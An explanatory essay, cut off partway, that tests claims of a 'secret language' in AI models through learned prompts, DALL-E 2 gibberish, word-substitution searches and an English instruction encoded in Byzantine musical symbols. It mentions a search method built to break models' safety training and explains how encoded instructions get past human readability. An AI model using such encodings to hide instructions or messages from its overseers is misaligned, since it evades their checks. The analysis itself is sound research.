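# Do language models have a "secret language"? Unreadable prompts and how brittle they are

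## Background: tokens, learned prompts and what the claim says

A language model is a program that computes which text is likely to follow a given text. The text a user supplies is called the prompt, and most people write prompts in ordinary sentences. Since about 2019, researchers have also used algorithms to write them. The algorithm changes a prompt bit by bit, keeps the changes that raise a score, and often ends with a string that looks like nonsense. One such string, "StaffAreaFocusHardware Advisory", makes a model sort news articles by topic, and can do so better than a carefully written instruction.

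A learned prompt is one that an algorithm found by maximising a score. An unreadable prompt is a learned prompt that works on a model but has no clear meaning for a human reader. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, note that the literature discusses such prompts as a "secret language". Taken literally, the phrase means that models have picked up a vocabulary, perhaps even a grammar, that nobody taught them and nobody can read. To judge that claim, readers need to know something about what a model receives when someone types a prompt, and how a search finds strings that no person would type.

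### From text to next-token probabilities

Before a language model processes a text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few bytes. A common way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, demonstrate on the ten-character text A B D C A B E C A B. The most frequent pair of neighbours is A B, so the algorithm adds AB to the vocabulary and the text shrinks to seven tokens. The most frequent pair is then C AB, and merging it leaves five tokens. On a real corpus, the algorithm performs tens of thousands of merges and produces a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 entries.

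Most common English words have their own token, usually with the preceding space included. Rarer words split into several tokens, and so do many words in other languages, because English dominates the training text. In one example from Jurafsky and Martin, a 14-word English recipe sentence takes 18 tokens, while its 16-word Spanish version takes 33; the Spanish "hondo" (deep) splits into "h" and "ondo". The vocabulary therefore contains many items that people would type only as part of something longer, such as word fragments from several languages, scraps of program code and runs of punctuation. A search algorithm can put any of these tokens anywhere in a prompt, which explains much of why learned prompts look strange.

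Each token has a number that identifies a row in a large table. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows how GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, converts "Hello world" into tokens 15496 and 995, which correspond to two of the table's 50,257 rows. Each row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) adjusted during training. After looking up these vectors, the model computes with them and no longer uses the letters.

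At the end of that computation, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With a vocabulary of only three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probability of a longer text is the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it (Hewitt, 2025, *COMS 4705* lecture notes). So if a prompt gives the first token of an answer a probability of 0.5, and the second token, after the first, a probability of 0.2, the two-token answer has a probability of 0.1.

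Nothing in this procedure checks whether the prompt makes sense. Any sequence of tokens selects rows from the table, and any sequence of rows produces a full set of probabilities, so even a nonsense prompt always gets a response. We still need to explain why a particular nonsense prompt gets a useful response.

### Two measures: perplexity and KL divergence

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. It is e raised to the average of −log(probability) over the text's tokens, so a text whose every token had a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Unreadable prompts can have extremely high perplexity. *RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that its learned prompts for one rewriting task had an average perplexity of about 254,000 under a GPT-2 model, with a spread nearly as large, compared with 82.1 for prompts that were forced to be fluent. Giving each of GPT-2's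 50,257 tokens an equal probability would produce a perplexity of 50,257, so on average the model gave the learned prompts a lower probability than uniform guessing would.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two probability distributions, P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × [log P(x) − log Q(x)]

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they are identical. Suppose one prompt makes a model answer "yes" or "no" with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and another makes it 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence from the first to the second is about 0.51, and from the second to the first about 0.37. Because the two values differ, KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, and the order has to be stated.

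In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) use the measure to compare prompts by their effects. They sample outputs from the model under the first prompt, compute each output's log probability under both prompts, and average the differences. Two prompts can be close on this measure without sharing any words.

### Hard prompts and soft prompts

A hard prompt consists of real tokens, so anyone can type it and give it to any model. "Is this review positive?" and "StaffAreaFocusHardware Advisory" are both hard prompts. Some authors write "discrete prompt" instead, and the survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) treats the two terms as synonyms. A soft prompt consists of vectors fed to the model directly, and these vectors need not match any token in the vocabulary. For example, if a toy vocabulary had only two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), a soft prompt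 could still contain (0.4, 0.7), which matches neither.

Soft prompts are easier to learn because an algorithm can repeatedly adjust each number a little in whichever direction improves the score. But the vectors have meaning only within one model's internal space, so a soft prompt will not work on another model. Deng and colleagues list this among the reasons for preferring real tokens. For the same reason, soft prompts provide little evidence about whether different models share a language, and the argument is mostly about hard prompts.

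Hard prompts are difficult to search for because tokens are discrete, so an algorithm cannot move one percent of the way from "good" to "great". There are also too many prompts to try them all. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows 50,257⁵ five-token prompts, or roughly 3 × 10²³.

### How gradient-guided token search works

The usual solution is to use the model's gradients to estimate which swaps are worth trying. This method goes back to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to find small edits that fool a text classifier. In one example, changing a single letter ("mood" to "mooP") in a news item about Soweto switched the classifier's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

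The same guess can serve a more constructive purpose. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used it to get a model to label film reviews as positive or negative. Their models, BERT and RoBERTa, fill in blanks, so every input consisted of the review, then a few "trigger" tokens, then a blank. The search had to find one set of triggers to use with all the reviews. To get a label, Shin and colleagues added up the probabilities of several words that stood for "positive" in the blank, and did the same for "negative". An automatic step had chosen those words, so the positive ones included "marvelous" but also "Cris" and "philanthrop".

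The score is the probability of the correct label. For convenience, it is converted into a loss, −log(probability), which the search tries to lower. The triggers start as placeholders. The program runs a batch of labelled reviews through the model (a forward pass) and computes the loss. It then works backwards through the same calculation (a backward pass) to get the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would change if each number in a trigger's embedding were increased slightly.

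Write e_a for the embedding of the token now in place and e_b for that of a possible replacement. The estimated change in loss from swapping a for b is

(e_b − e_a) · gradient

where the dot means: multiply the matching numbers and add the results. Take embeddings with just two numbers, a gradient of (0.5, −1.0) and a current token at (1, 0). A candidate at (0, 1) differs from the current token by (−1, 1), so the estimate is −1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1.0) = −1.5. A candidate at (1, −1) differs by (0, −1), which gives +1.0. The first swap should lower the loss and the second should raise it, so the search tries the first. (Shin and colleagues work with the log-probability instead of the loss, which flips the sign, and they leave out e_a because it is the same for every candidate. The ranking does not change.)

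The estimate can be badly wrong, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and replacing one token with another is a large one. If the loss in the toy case was 2.0, the estimated loss after the swap would be 0.5, but the true figure might be 1.6 or 2.3. So the program takes the candidates with the best estimates (10 or 100 of them in the sentiment experiments), puts each into the prompt, and runs the model again to compute the actual loss. It keeps the best candidate and starts the next round. At the end, it returns the prompt that did best on reviews held back from the search.

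Using the gradient saves computation. Five triggers and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 250,000 single swaps. Each would otherwise need its own forward pass, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains, but the gradient lets the search rank them all after one backward pass. Even so, Shin and colleagues needed two days on eight graphics cards to run the sentiment search over all the settings they compared. The best triggers for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With them, the model classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt.

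In 2020, AutoPrompt turned HotFlip's swaps, from 2017, into a search for a block of tokens shared by all inputs. In 2023, other researchers designed Greedy Coordinate Gradient to make models break their safety training. It extended the search to candidate swaps at every position in the block. Melamed and colleagues use this algorithm for harmless prompts, and *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) uses its own variant for the same purpose.

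Two features of these searches matter for the argument about language. First, the score does not include readability unless someone adds a term for it, and very few of the 10²³ possible strings are readable, so an unreadable result is unsurprising. Second, the result depends on the path the search takes. Wang and colleagues saw this in a simpler search that only deletes tokens from an ordinary prompt. Changing the order in which it tried deletions produced different prompts, with clearly different accuracy. A learned prompt is one good string found by a particular run. Another run might have found a different one, so it would be rash to treat either as *the* expression for the task.

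### What the "secret language" claim says

*No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024), an essay on what language models can tell linguists about human language learning, makes the boldest version of the claim. It starts from the kind of result just described, in which a model often names a country's capital correctly when asked in plain English, but does so more often when given a learned string of nonsense words followed by the country's name. The essay concludes that in the course of learning English, models "learn a secret language, an impossible language", meaning one that humans could not acquire. It argues that all learners generalize beyond their examples, but that a model learns this secret language along with English, whereas a child who hears English learns just English.

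Others have claimed less, or something different. Deng and colleagues wrote in 2022 of the "so-called 'secret language'" and left its patterns for later study. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, hold that certain unreadable strings keep their meaning for models and that many models can use them. For Rakotonirina and colleagues, much of the mystery comes down to the way models process any text, ordinary sentences included. These positions are hard to compare as long as "language" covers all of them. The claim is easier to handle as four separate tests:

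1. The string works on a model although people cannot read it.
2. Its parts have stable meanings. A token that contributes "film" or "negative" in one string should contribute the same in another.
3. The parts combine by rule, so that someone who knows the parts and their order can predict what a new combination will do.
4. Different models share it, including models that played no part in the search.

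Every unreadable prompt passes the first test by definition, so passing it shows very little. A safe's combination also works, but it contains no readable message. Its digits mean nothing by themselves, rearranging them does not produce a new instruction, and they do not open a different safe. HotFlip's typo is an example from a real model. "mooP" pushed a news item into the science category, but it would be odd to call it the classifier's word for science. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* concedes much of this in a footnote, which says such sequences could be found "almost by design" because English prompts are not perfect for a model and an optimiser searches for improvements. The footnote still treats the amount of room for improvement as a sign of how far the model's world extends beyond English. That may be so, but having many inputs that affect a model is a much weaker property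 than having a language.

A prompt can seem to pass the second and third tests just because it contains ordinary English. Wang and colleagues describe a popular 2022 prompt that tells the model to work the problem out "step by step to be sure we have the right answer". With it, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of that year, solved 81.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. With the shortened version, "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", it solved 86.7%. The shortened version is ungrammatical English that the model can still use. Its parts have stable meanings, but these are their usual English meanings, and any reader can guess what the prompt is for. A stable meaning is evidence for a *secret* language only if the token's normal use does not explain it.

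The fourth test, transfer, is open to a similar doubt. A prompt transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was found on, which is evidence that the effect isn't a quirk of one set of weights. But models learn from overlapping text, so a string containing "stars" or "review" may transfer just because both models learned those English words. Transfer is stronger evidence when the tokens responsible for the effect have no visible link to the task.

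### Two kinds of brittleness

Researchers usually probe unreadable prompts by changing either the prompt or the model and checking whether the prompt still works. Edit brittleness means that a prompt loses its effect when someone removes, replaces or reorders its tokens. For example, a model using a learned prompt might label 90% of reviews correctly, but only 60% after someone deletes the prompt's third token or swaps two tokens. Model brittleness means that the same prompt loses its effect when the model changes, such as when the company behind it releases a newer version to replace it. This is more awkward for anyone who relies on the prompt, because they may not have changed anything themselves.

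Edit brittleness and model brittleness also have different causes. Some edit brittleness is expected because the search chose each token over tested alternatives that scored worse at that position. Model brittleness arises because the gradients and scores came from one model's weights. A search can counter this by using more than one model. Duan and colleagues, for example, score every candidate string on two models together.

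The second and third tests mainly involve editing the string, and the fourth involves changing the model. If a string works less well after shuffling, it may have something like a grammar, or it may work only as a whole, like the safe's combination. If it works just as well, it may be a loose bag of keywords. Ordinary sentences are also sensitive to edits. For example, "the dog bit the man" changes meaning when its nouns are swapped. The informative experiments therefore make the same edit to an ordinary prompt and compare how much less well each prompt works.

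The two kinds of brittleness are also partly related. Rakotonirina and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment, by a team with the same first author, in which the learned prompts that transferred best contained more English words than the others and depended less on token order.

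## Claims of a hidden vocabulary: made-up words, swapped words and rare symbols

Taken literally, a secret language would need strings that mean something to a model and nothing to a person. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers offered three different sets of candidates. One team copied made-up words from computer-generated pictures. Another used gradients to find odd replacements for words in ordinary sentences. In the third case, a researcher wrote an English instruction in characters meant for Byzantine church music, and several chat models followed it. Only the replacement words came from a search algorithm, so optimisation cannot explain why the other two sets look strange.

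### Gibberish in DALL-E 2's pictures

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, generated pictures from written captions. Given a caption such as "An image of the word airplane", it often drew letters that spelled nothing. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, argued that these letters were not random.

Their method required only the ability to submit captions. They asked for a scene that would contain writing, such as "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles," then copied the gibberish out of the picture and submitted it as a caption by itself. "Vicootes" produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. They repeated the farmers experiment and found a third phrase, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which sometimes produced bugs. They suggested that the farmers were talking about birds that interfere with their vegetables.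 In another picture, two whales talked about food, and their subtitle ("Wa ch zod ahaakes rea.") produced seafood when used as a caption.

This kind of fit is easy to find after the fact. Farmers might talk about vegetables, birds, insects, soil or the weather, so a picture of almost anything rural would have looked like a translation of their subtitles.

Daras and Dimakis also checked whether the phrases behaved like words in a sentence. The prompt "An image of a cartoon apoploe vesrreaitais" produced cartoon birds. In some other styles the phrase produced flying insects instead, so its consistent meaning was closer to "something that flies" than to "bird". They then combined two phrases in the caption "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons". Only some of the images showed birds eating bugs.

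This is weak evidence of a grammar. The English word "eating" supplied the relation between the two phrases, and birds are often photographed with insects in their beaks, so a model that got only "bird" and "small creature" from the caption might well draw that scene. Swapping the two phrases would have been a harder test, because hardly any pictures show insects eating birds. If the model still drew an insect eating a bird, the order of the phrases would have to be affecting the image.

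Daras and Dimakis acknowledged the limits of their results. The bug phrase produced bugs or pests in about half the images, and mostly other animals in the rest. Many of the other strings they copied out produced random images. They said reliable strings were hard to find, and they found theirs by trying various captions, selecting parts of the gibberish and testing them for consistency. This manual search has the same bias as an automatic one, because the examples don't include the strings that failed. If the gibberish were DALL-E 2's own language, we would expect most of it to work.

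Daras and Dimakis also offered an explanation that involves no language. DALL-E 2 used CLIP, another OpenAI model, to turn each caption into a vector, and CLIP had learned to place captions and matching images close together. They conjectured that the vector for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" happens to lie near the vector for "bird". If so, the phrase resembles HotFlip's "mooP", an input that the model maps to the wrong place. The conjecture doesn't explain why this phrase would land near birds in particular.

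### Fragments of real words

The tokenizer offers a possible explanation. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, points out that CLIP's tokenizer splits rare words into fragments, and that the phrase's first two fragments, "apo" and "plo", also begin the words Apodidae and Ploceidae. These are the scientific names of two bird families, the swifts and the weavers. CLIP learned from captions collected from the internet, where a caption containing "Apodidae" very probably belonged to a picture of a bird. The fragments could therefore have led CLIP to associate the phrase with birds, even though nobody had ever written it before.

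Millière presents this as a possible explanation, and perhaps only a partial one. His experiments support it indirectly by showing that gibberish deliberately built from fragments of real words can work as a prompt. He joined pieces of the words for "birds" in Italian (*uccelli*), French (*oiseaux*), German (*Vögel*) and Spanish (*pájaros*) into "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 drew birds. The same method produced "insekafetti" for bugs, "farpapmaripterling" for butterflies and "coniglapkaninc" for rabbits. It also worked for less concrete ideas, such as "exaspenttausacion" for exasperation. Millière calls this macaronic prompting, after the old term for verse that mixes languages.

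Millière reports sample images rather than success rates, but he did not hand-pick the samples for his list of invented words, and he describes them as highly consistent. His method is also far more dependable than copying subtitles, because he chose the meaning first and then made the word. Daras and Dimakis had to try string after string to find out what each one did.

Millière found that he did not have to cut the words where the tokenizer does. "Voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" use arbitrary pieces of the same four words, and they produced images of birds just as well. A loose resemblance in spelling can therefore be enough, even without the exact tokens of a real word.

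He tested that looser resemblance with made-up words that need not contain any meaningful part of a real one. "Vacyloraxin" and "walbotricypofen" sound like drugs, and DALL-E 2 produced matching images. "Woldenbüchel" produced views of a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" an old Italian town. He also put English roots into false Latin. The prompt "cutiosus adorablensis" produced cute mammals, and "scariosus ferocianensis" produced scorpions and similar creatures. A person who had never seen these words could guess most of the results, as we do with a new brand name or the name of a character in a fantasy novel.

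Invented words could also be combined in one prompt, with some success. "A farpapmaripterling lands on a feuerpompbomber" was meant to produce an image of a butterfly on a firefighter. As in the caption about birds eating bugs, English provided the sentence structure and the invented words served as nouns. Millière says complex prompts of this kind need English, or another language well represented in the training data, as a scaffold.

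He then gave some of the words to DALL-E mini, an unrelated image generator with a different design, training data and tokenizer. Many worked there too, which would be a strange coincidence if they were quirks of one model, but is to be expected if both models learned from captions in several European languages. Some failed, however. "Farpapmaripterling" produced mushrooms on DALL-E mini, although "maripofarterling", made from the same languages' words for butterfly, produced butterflies on both models. "Voiscellpajaraux" produced houses on DALL-E mini instead of birds. Millière suggests that DALL-E mini may have responded to the French look of the whole word, since the houses had a French style, while DALL-E 2 picked up the pieces of words for birds inside it.

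This leaves little for a hidden vocabulary to explain. The fragments have fairly stable associations, but these come from ordinary words in Latin, Italian, German and other languages. For this reason, Millière thinks the phrase "hidden vocabulary" may be misleading. He offers no comparable derivation for "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which may just be a string whose vector landed near small animals about half the time.

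### SecretFinding: swapping words while keeping the answer

The DALL-E 2 paper inspired a search for the same effect in language models. *Investigating the Existence of "Secret Language" in Language Models* (Wang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) examines whether the effect occurs in different models and whether it depends on context. Its method, SecretFinding, looks for words that can replace an important word in a sentence without changing the model's output. If "The women are doing burg" produces the same output as "The women are doing yoga", the model may treat "burg" as meaning "yoga".

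They tested five models, each on a different task:

| Model | Task | What the search changed |
|---|---|---|
| Electra | label a film review as positive or negative | the review |
| ALBERT | decide whether two sentences are paraphrases | the first sentence |
| DistilBERT | decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | the second sentence |
| RoBERTa | find the answer to a question in a passage | the question |
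| CLIP | find the image that matches a caption | the caption |

*Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models* (2023), a revised version of the paper, describes the full procedure. The program first estimates how much each word contributed to the model's output and picks the word that contributed most. It then represents this word as a row of numbers, one for each entry in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word itself and 0 everywhere else. It adds random noise to the row and uses gradients to adjust the noise until the model's output is close to the original output. Finally, it chooses the vocabulary entry with the largest number as the substitute.

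Suppose the vocabulary had only four entries: "tennis", "yoga", "chair" and "burg". The row for "yoga" is (0, 1, 0, 0). If the adjusted noise is (0.3, −0.9, 0.2, 0.8), the sum is (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8), and the program picks "burg", whose entry is largest. Until it picks a word, the program works with a blend of words, much like a soft prompt. A filter then discards synonyms, using a dictionary of word relations and the language model GPT-2 to check whether the old and new sentences mean similar things.

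The program made ten attempts at each sentence, each starting from different noise, and a sentence counted as a success if at least one attempt left the output unchanged. With one word replaced, success rates were between 89% and nearly 100% on the four language tasks, and 100% for CLIP. For comparison, Wang, Shi and Zhang used an older method that replaces words with their antonyms. It left the output unchanged for about half of the film reviews and much less often elsewhere.

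These rates are less impressive than they look, because an answer can easily stay the same by chance when there are few possible answers. Suppose a random word left a review's label unchanged half the time. With ten independent attempts, at least one would succeed for 99.9% of reviews (1 − 0.5¹⁰). This is only an illustration, since real attempts on the same sentence are not independent. The useful comparison would have been with random words, given the same ten attempts. Antonyms cannot stand in for random words, because they push the sentence towards the opposite answer and so are about the least likely replacements to leave the answer unchanged.

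One published example is a review calling the film *Gangs of New York* "an unapologetic mess". The search replaced "mess" with "dixon", and the model still labelled the review as negative. The review also says that the film's "only saving grace" is that it ends by blowing nearly everything up. A human reader who had never heard of a dixon would also call the review negative, so the example doesn't suggest that "dixon" means "mess" to the model.

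Other examples are harder to dismiss as lucky guesses, because the model had to choose among many possible spans of text. When the search replaced the whole question "What was the name of Beyonce's daughter?" with a string that began "arteryorio signalsahsfdceived newly tweet", RoBERTa still picked "Blue Ivy Carter" out of the passage. But success on this task fell steeply as the search replaced more words, from about 90% for one word to about 20% for ten. On the film reviews and paraphrases, which have only two possible labels, it never fell below about 88%. If the search could translate any word into the model's private language, the number of possible answers probably would not matter so much.

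Wang, Shi and Zhang also checked whether a replacement found in one sentence works in others. They replaced "yoga" with "burg" throughout the data for DistilBERT's task, and the output stayed the same for 162 of 231 examples. The same swap left RoBERTa's output unchanged for 10 of 11 questions. Replacing "people" with "Async", a swap found on DistilBERT, left 45,946 of 47,947 outputs unchanged on that model's task and all 1,759 unchanged on RoBERTa's. They concluded that the models consistently confuse such words with the originals.

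Supporting that conclusion requires ruling out a simpler explanation, that the word "people" seldom affects the answer. For example, a question about how many people live in Warsaw is still clear without it. If the word seldom matters, "async" could replace it in any model and any context, and so could a blank.

The same doubt applies to GPT-3 and ChatGPT, on which Wang, Shi and Zhang tried some replacements, asking the questions without their passages. They replaced "English" in a question about another name for the Amazon rainforest, but the rest of the question was enough to answer it, and both systems still gave "Amazon Jungle or the Amazonia". When the missing word was harder to recover, as in a question about Gaussian integers, ChatGPT replied that it did not understand, and GPT-3 gave a different, wrong answer.

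### Why an unchanged answer is not a translation

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* that models can keep the same answer after nearly the whole question is deleted. They repeatedly deleted the word that mattered least to the model's prediction, and stopped when any further deletion would change it. One passage described how Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on his experiments in Colorado Springs. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. With the question reduced to "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

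The model must have picked a likely answer from the passage without needing the question, so it makes no sense to treat "did" as the model's word for the whole question.

This happened in all three tasks Feng and colleagues tried, which were reading comprehension, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about images. The shortened inputs had about two words on average. Human scores on reading comprehension fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 with the shortened questions. When people compared the model's shortened questions with questions shortened at random, they preferred each about equally often. The procedure did not allow the models' predictions to change.

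Feng and colleagues attribute the effect to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for being confident in the right answer to a sensible question, but it includes no senseless questions for which the model should be unsure. To test this explanation, they trained the models further to give uncertain predictions on the shortened inputs. Fewer words could then be deleted without changing the model's answer. Reading comprehension questions kept an average of 5.0 words instead of 2.3, and accuracy on normal questions hardly changed. This suggests that a good part of the effect came from overconfidence that further training could reduce with little change in accuracy.

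Importance scores of the kind used in these two experiments are unstable, so a word's high score in the original sentence does not prove that the model needs it. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, Feng and colleagues saw "advertisement" go from the most important word to the least important after one other word was deleted. This weakens an argument that someone could make for the secret language, which is that Feng and colleagues deleted the *least* important words, whereas SecretFinding replaced the *most* important one, which the model should not be able to ignore.

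Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) had already named inputs of this sort in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They call an example obstinate if a change to its meaning changes the correct answer but not the model's answer. In their example, BERT classified two questions about how analog and digital systems differ as duplicates with 92% confidence. When they changed "difference" to "sameness" in one question, BERT's confidence rose to 98%. By the logic of SecretFinding, "sameness" would be a secret word for "difference". The simpler reading is that BERT relied on the shared topic and gave too little weight to the word that changed the meaning.

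Wang, Shi and Zhang seem to have come to agree with this description. In the abstract of their paper's first version, posted on 24 July 2023, they wrote that models seem to have a hidden vocabulary. By 18 August they had changed the title, renamed the method GradObstinate and described the effect as a fault. They wrote in the revised abstract that the model's prediction stays the same "even though it should" change.

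Feng's deletions and Chen's antonyms don't prove that every replacement worked because the word had no effect on the answer. Following the gradients may sometimes have led to a token that pushes the model in the same direction as the original word. Showing this would require a case where the word changes the answer. For example, a researcher could describe women stretching on mats and ask the model whether they are doing burg, then whether they are doing some other random word. If the model said yes only to "burg", the word would have something like the meaning of "yoga". An unchanged answer can't show this without such a comparison, and later work on scrambled passages made these comparisons central.

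### English in Byzantine musical symbols

In the third case, unlike the others, the strings contain a message that anyone with the key can read. Erziev (2025), in *À la recherche du sens perdu*, showed that OpenAI's GPT-4o could interpret a string of Byzantine musical symbols as the English instruction "say abracadabra". The symbols come from a notation for chant and have nothing to do with the sounds or meanings of English. They have a block of numbers in Unicode, the catalogue that gives each character a number (The Unicode Standard, *Byzantine Musical Symbols*).

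To make the string, one adds 118,784, the number where the musical block starts, to the number of each English letter. The letter "a" has number 97, so it becomes character 118,881, "b" becomes 118,882, and so on. This is a Caesar cipher, in which every letter moves by the same amount, except that the letters move far outside the alphabet.

A tokenizer does not work with these character numbers, though. It works with bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and a standard called UTF-8 determines which bytes represent which character. An ordinary English letter takes one byte. A Byzantine musical symbol takes four, and they work out as follows for the symbol that replaces "a":

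1. Write 118,881 in binary with 21 digits: 000011101000001100001.
2. Split the digits into groups of three, six, six and six: 000, 011101, 000001, 100001.
3. Put 11110 in front of the first group and 10 in front of each of the others. UTF-8 uses these markers to show where a four-byte character starts and continues.
4. Read the results as ordinary numbers: 11110000 is 240, 10011101 is 157, 10000001 is 129 and 10100001 is 161.

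The symbol for "b" has the bytes 240, 157, 129 and 162, and the symbol for "z" has 240, 157, 129 and 186. The symbols for all the lowercase letters share the first three bytes. The last byte is the original letter's number plus 64 (for "b", 98 + 64 = 162), because its final six binary digits are the same as the letter's. So the English text is still there in every fourth byte, and the other three are filler.

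*Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025), a blog post that followed Erziev's paper, shows how the pattern appears in the tokens. OpenAI's public o200k tokenizer turns the symbol for "a" into tokens 43120, 223 and 94, and the symbol for "b" into 43120, 223 and 95. With one exception, at "m", the first two tokens stay the same through the alphabet and the third goes up by one each time. A model could in principle learn to ignore the repeated pair and map each final token to a letter.

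The post acknowledges limits to this explanation. A model computes with the tokens' vectors, and neighbouring token numbers do not guarantee neighbouring vectors. Anthropic also keeps Claude's tokenizer private, so nobody outside the company can check whether it follows the same pattern. The biggest gap is that the explanation doesn't show why any model would have learned this cipher, since people rarely write English in Byzantine notation. Erziev, who had started from a similar idea about tokenization, calls it pure speculation and doubts that tokenization alone is enough.

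Erziev did not stop at musical symbols. He kept the part of the character number that holds the English letter and varied the rest, which gave 4,342 different encodings using characters of two, three or four bytes. He wrote "say abracadabra" in each, and sent it to 14 models of 2024 and early 2025, once by itself and once after the English word "decipher". A reply counted as a success if it contained a word within three single-letter edits of "abracadabra". Cost and usage limits meant that some models saw only some of the encodings. The main results were:

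| Model | Encodings tried | Understood with no hint | Understood after "decipher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,342 | 301 (6.9%) | 1,299 (29.9%) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4,342 | 90 (2.1%) | 449 (10.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 4,342 | 177 (4.1%) | 277 (6.4%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 4,342 | 93 (2.1%) | 144 (3.3%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,445 | 9 (0.6%) | 29 (2.0%) |
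| o1-mini | 990 | 5 (0.5%) | 16 (1.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 1,416 | 14 (1.0%) | 13 (0.9%) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4,342 | 24 (0.6%) | 41 (0.9%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 4,342 | 3 (0.1%) | 15 (0.3%) |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 4,342 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4,342 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages are shares of encodings and don't measure how well a model reads an encoding that suits it. The blog post tested this for the musical symbols, using six messages for each shift and not letting the model reason before answering. Decoding generally got worse as the shift grew, as one would expect if models had mostly seen small shifts in training, but it was nearly perfect at 118,784, far beyond that range. So the ability is not limited to one word, and Erziev's choice of "abracadabra" probably did not make the task artificially easy.

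He also tried moving the letter's binary digits from the end of the character to the beginning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then understood only 0.9% of the two-byte and three-byte encodings. In the original arrangement, it had understood about 8% of the three-byte ones without a hint. The letter's position within the bytes therefore matters, as the tokenization idea implies, but the few successes show that other factors matter too.

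Different encodings often worked on different models. With no hint, only 58 encodings worked on both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so most of the 177 that worked on the June version failed on the October one. This is an example of model brittleness, although some of the difference must be chance, because Erziev tried each encoding only once under each condition. The overlap can also be large. Of the 24 encodings that worked on Qwen2.5 32B, 21 also worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with about two expected if the two sets were unrelated. Some encodings seem to be easier for models in general, even models trained by different companies.

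There may be less of a mystery with models that reason step by step before answering. Erziev noticed that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, suggested in its written reasoning that the message was a substitution cipher and then worked it out, though he did not study this systematically. A person would solve the same puzzle this way without having a secret language of their own.

### How the candidates do on the four tests

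| Test | DALL-E 2 phrases | SecretFinding's replacements | Byzantine symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works although people cannot read it | Yes for the bird phrase; half the time for the bug phrase | The answer stays the same, which may need no contribution from the new word | Yes, on some models |
| Parts have stable meanings | Partly, through fragments of real words | Not shown | Yes: one symbol for each letter |
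| Parts combine by rule | Sometimes, with English supplying the structure | Not shown | Yes, by English spelling and grammar |
| Different models share it | Untested for the original phrases; many of Millière's invented words transfer | Answers often stay the same on other models, as they would if the word did not matter | Partly |

The Byzantine symbols work best, but they are the least like a language that models invented, because they are English written in an unusual alphabet. How the models learned this cipher remains unexplained.

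The best-supported explanation for the DALL-E 2 phrases also involves human languages, in this case because the phrases contain pieces of real words. Of the three, only SecretFinding claims that arbitrary tokens have taken on new meanings, but its main measurement does not distinguish tokens with a new meaning from tokens with none. A string would be a better candidate for a hidden vocabulary only if it made a model do something specific that the model would not have done without it.

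## RLPrompt: short nonsense prompts that beat written instructions

We can learn more about what a strange word does from a clear rise in accuracy than from an unchanged answer. In 2022, Deng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to write prompts of two or five tokens that make a model better at a task. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a score (the reward) for each, and gradually does more of what scored well. Many of the resulting prompts look like nonsense, but they beat the written instructions that the team compared them with, and some also worked on models that weren't used in the search.

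### How RLPrompt writes a prompt

RLPrompt uses one model to write the prompt and another, the task model, to carry out the task. The writer is distilGPT-2, a small version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Deng and colleagues froze all of these and inserted a small trainable layer, with 3.1 million parameters of its own, just before the step that turns the model's final vector into token probabilities. For classification, each round of training has four steps:

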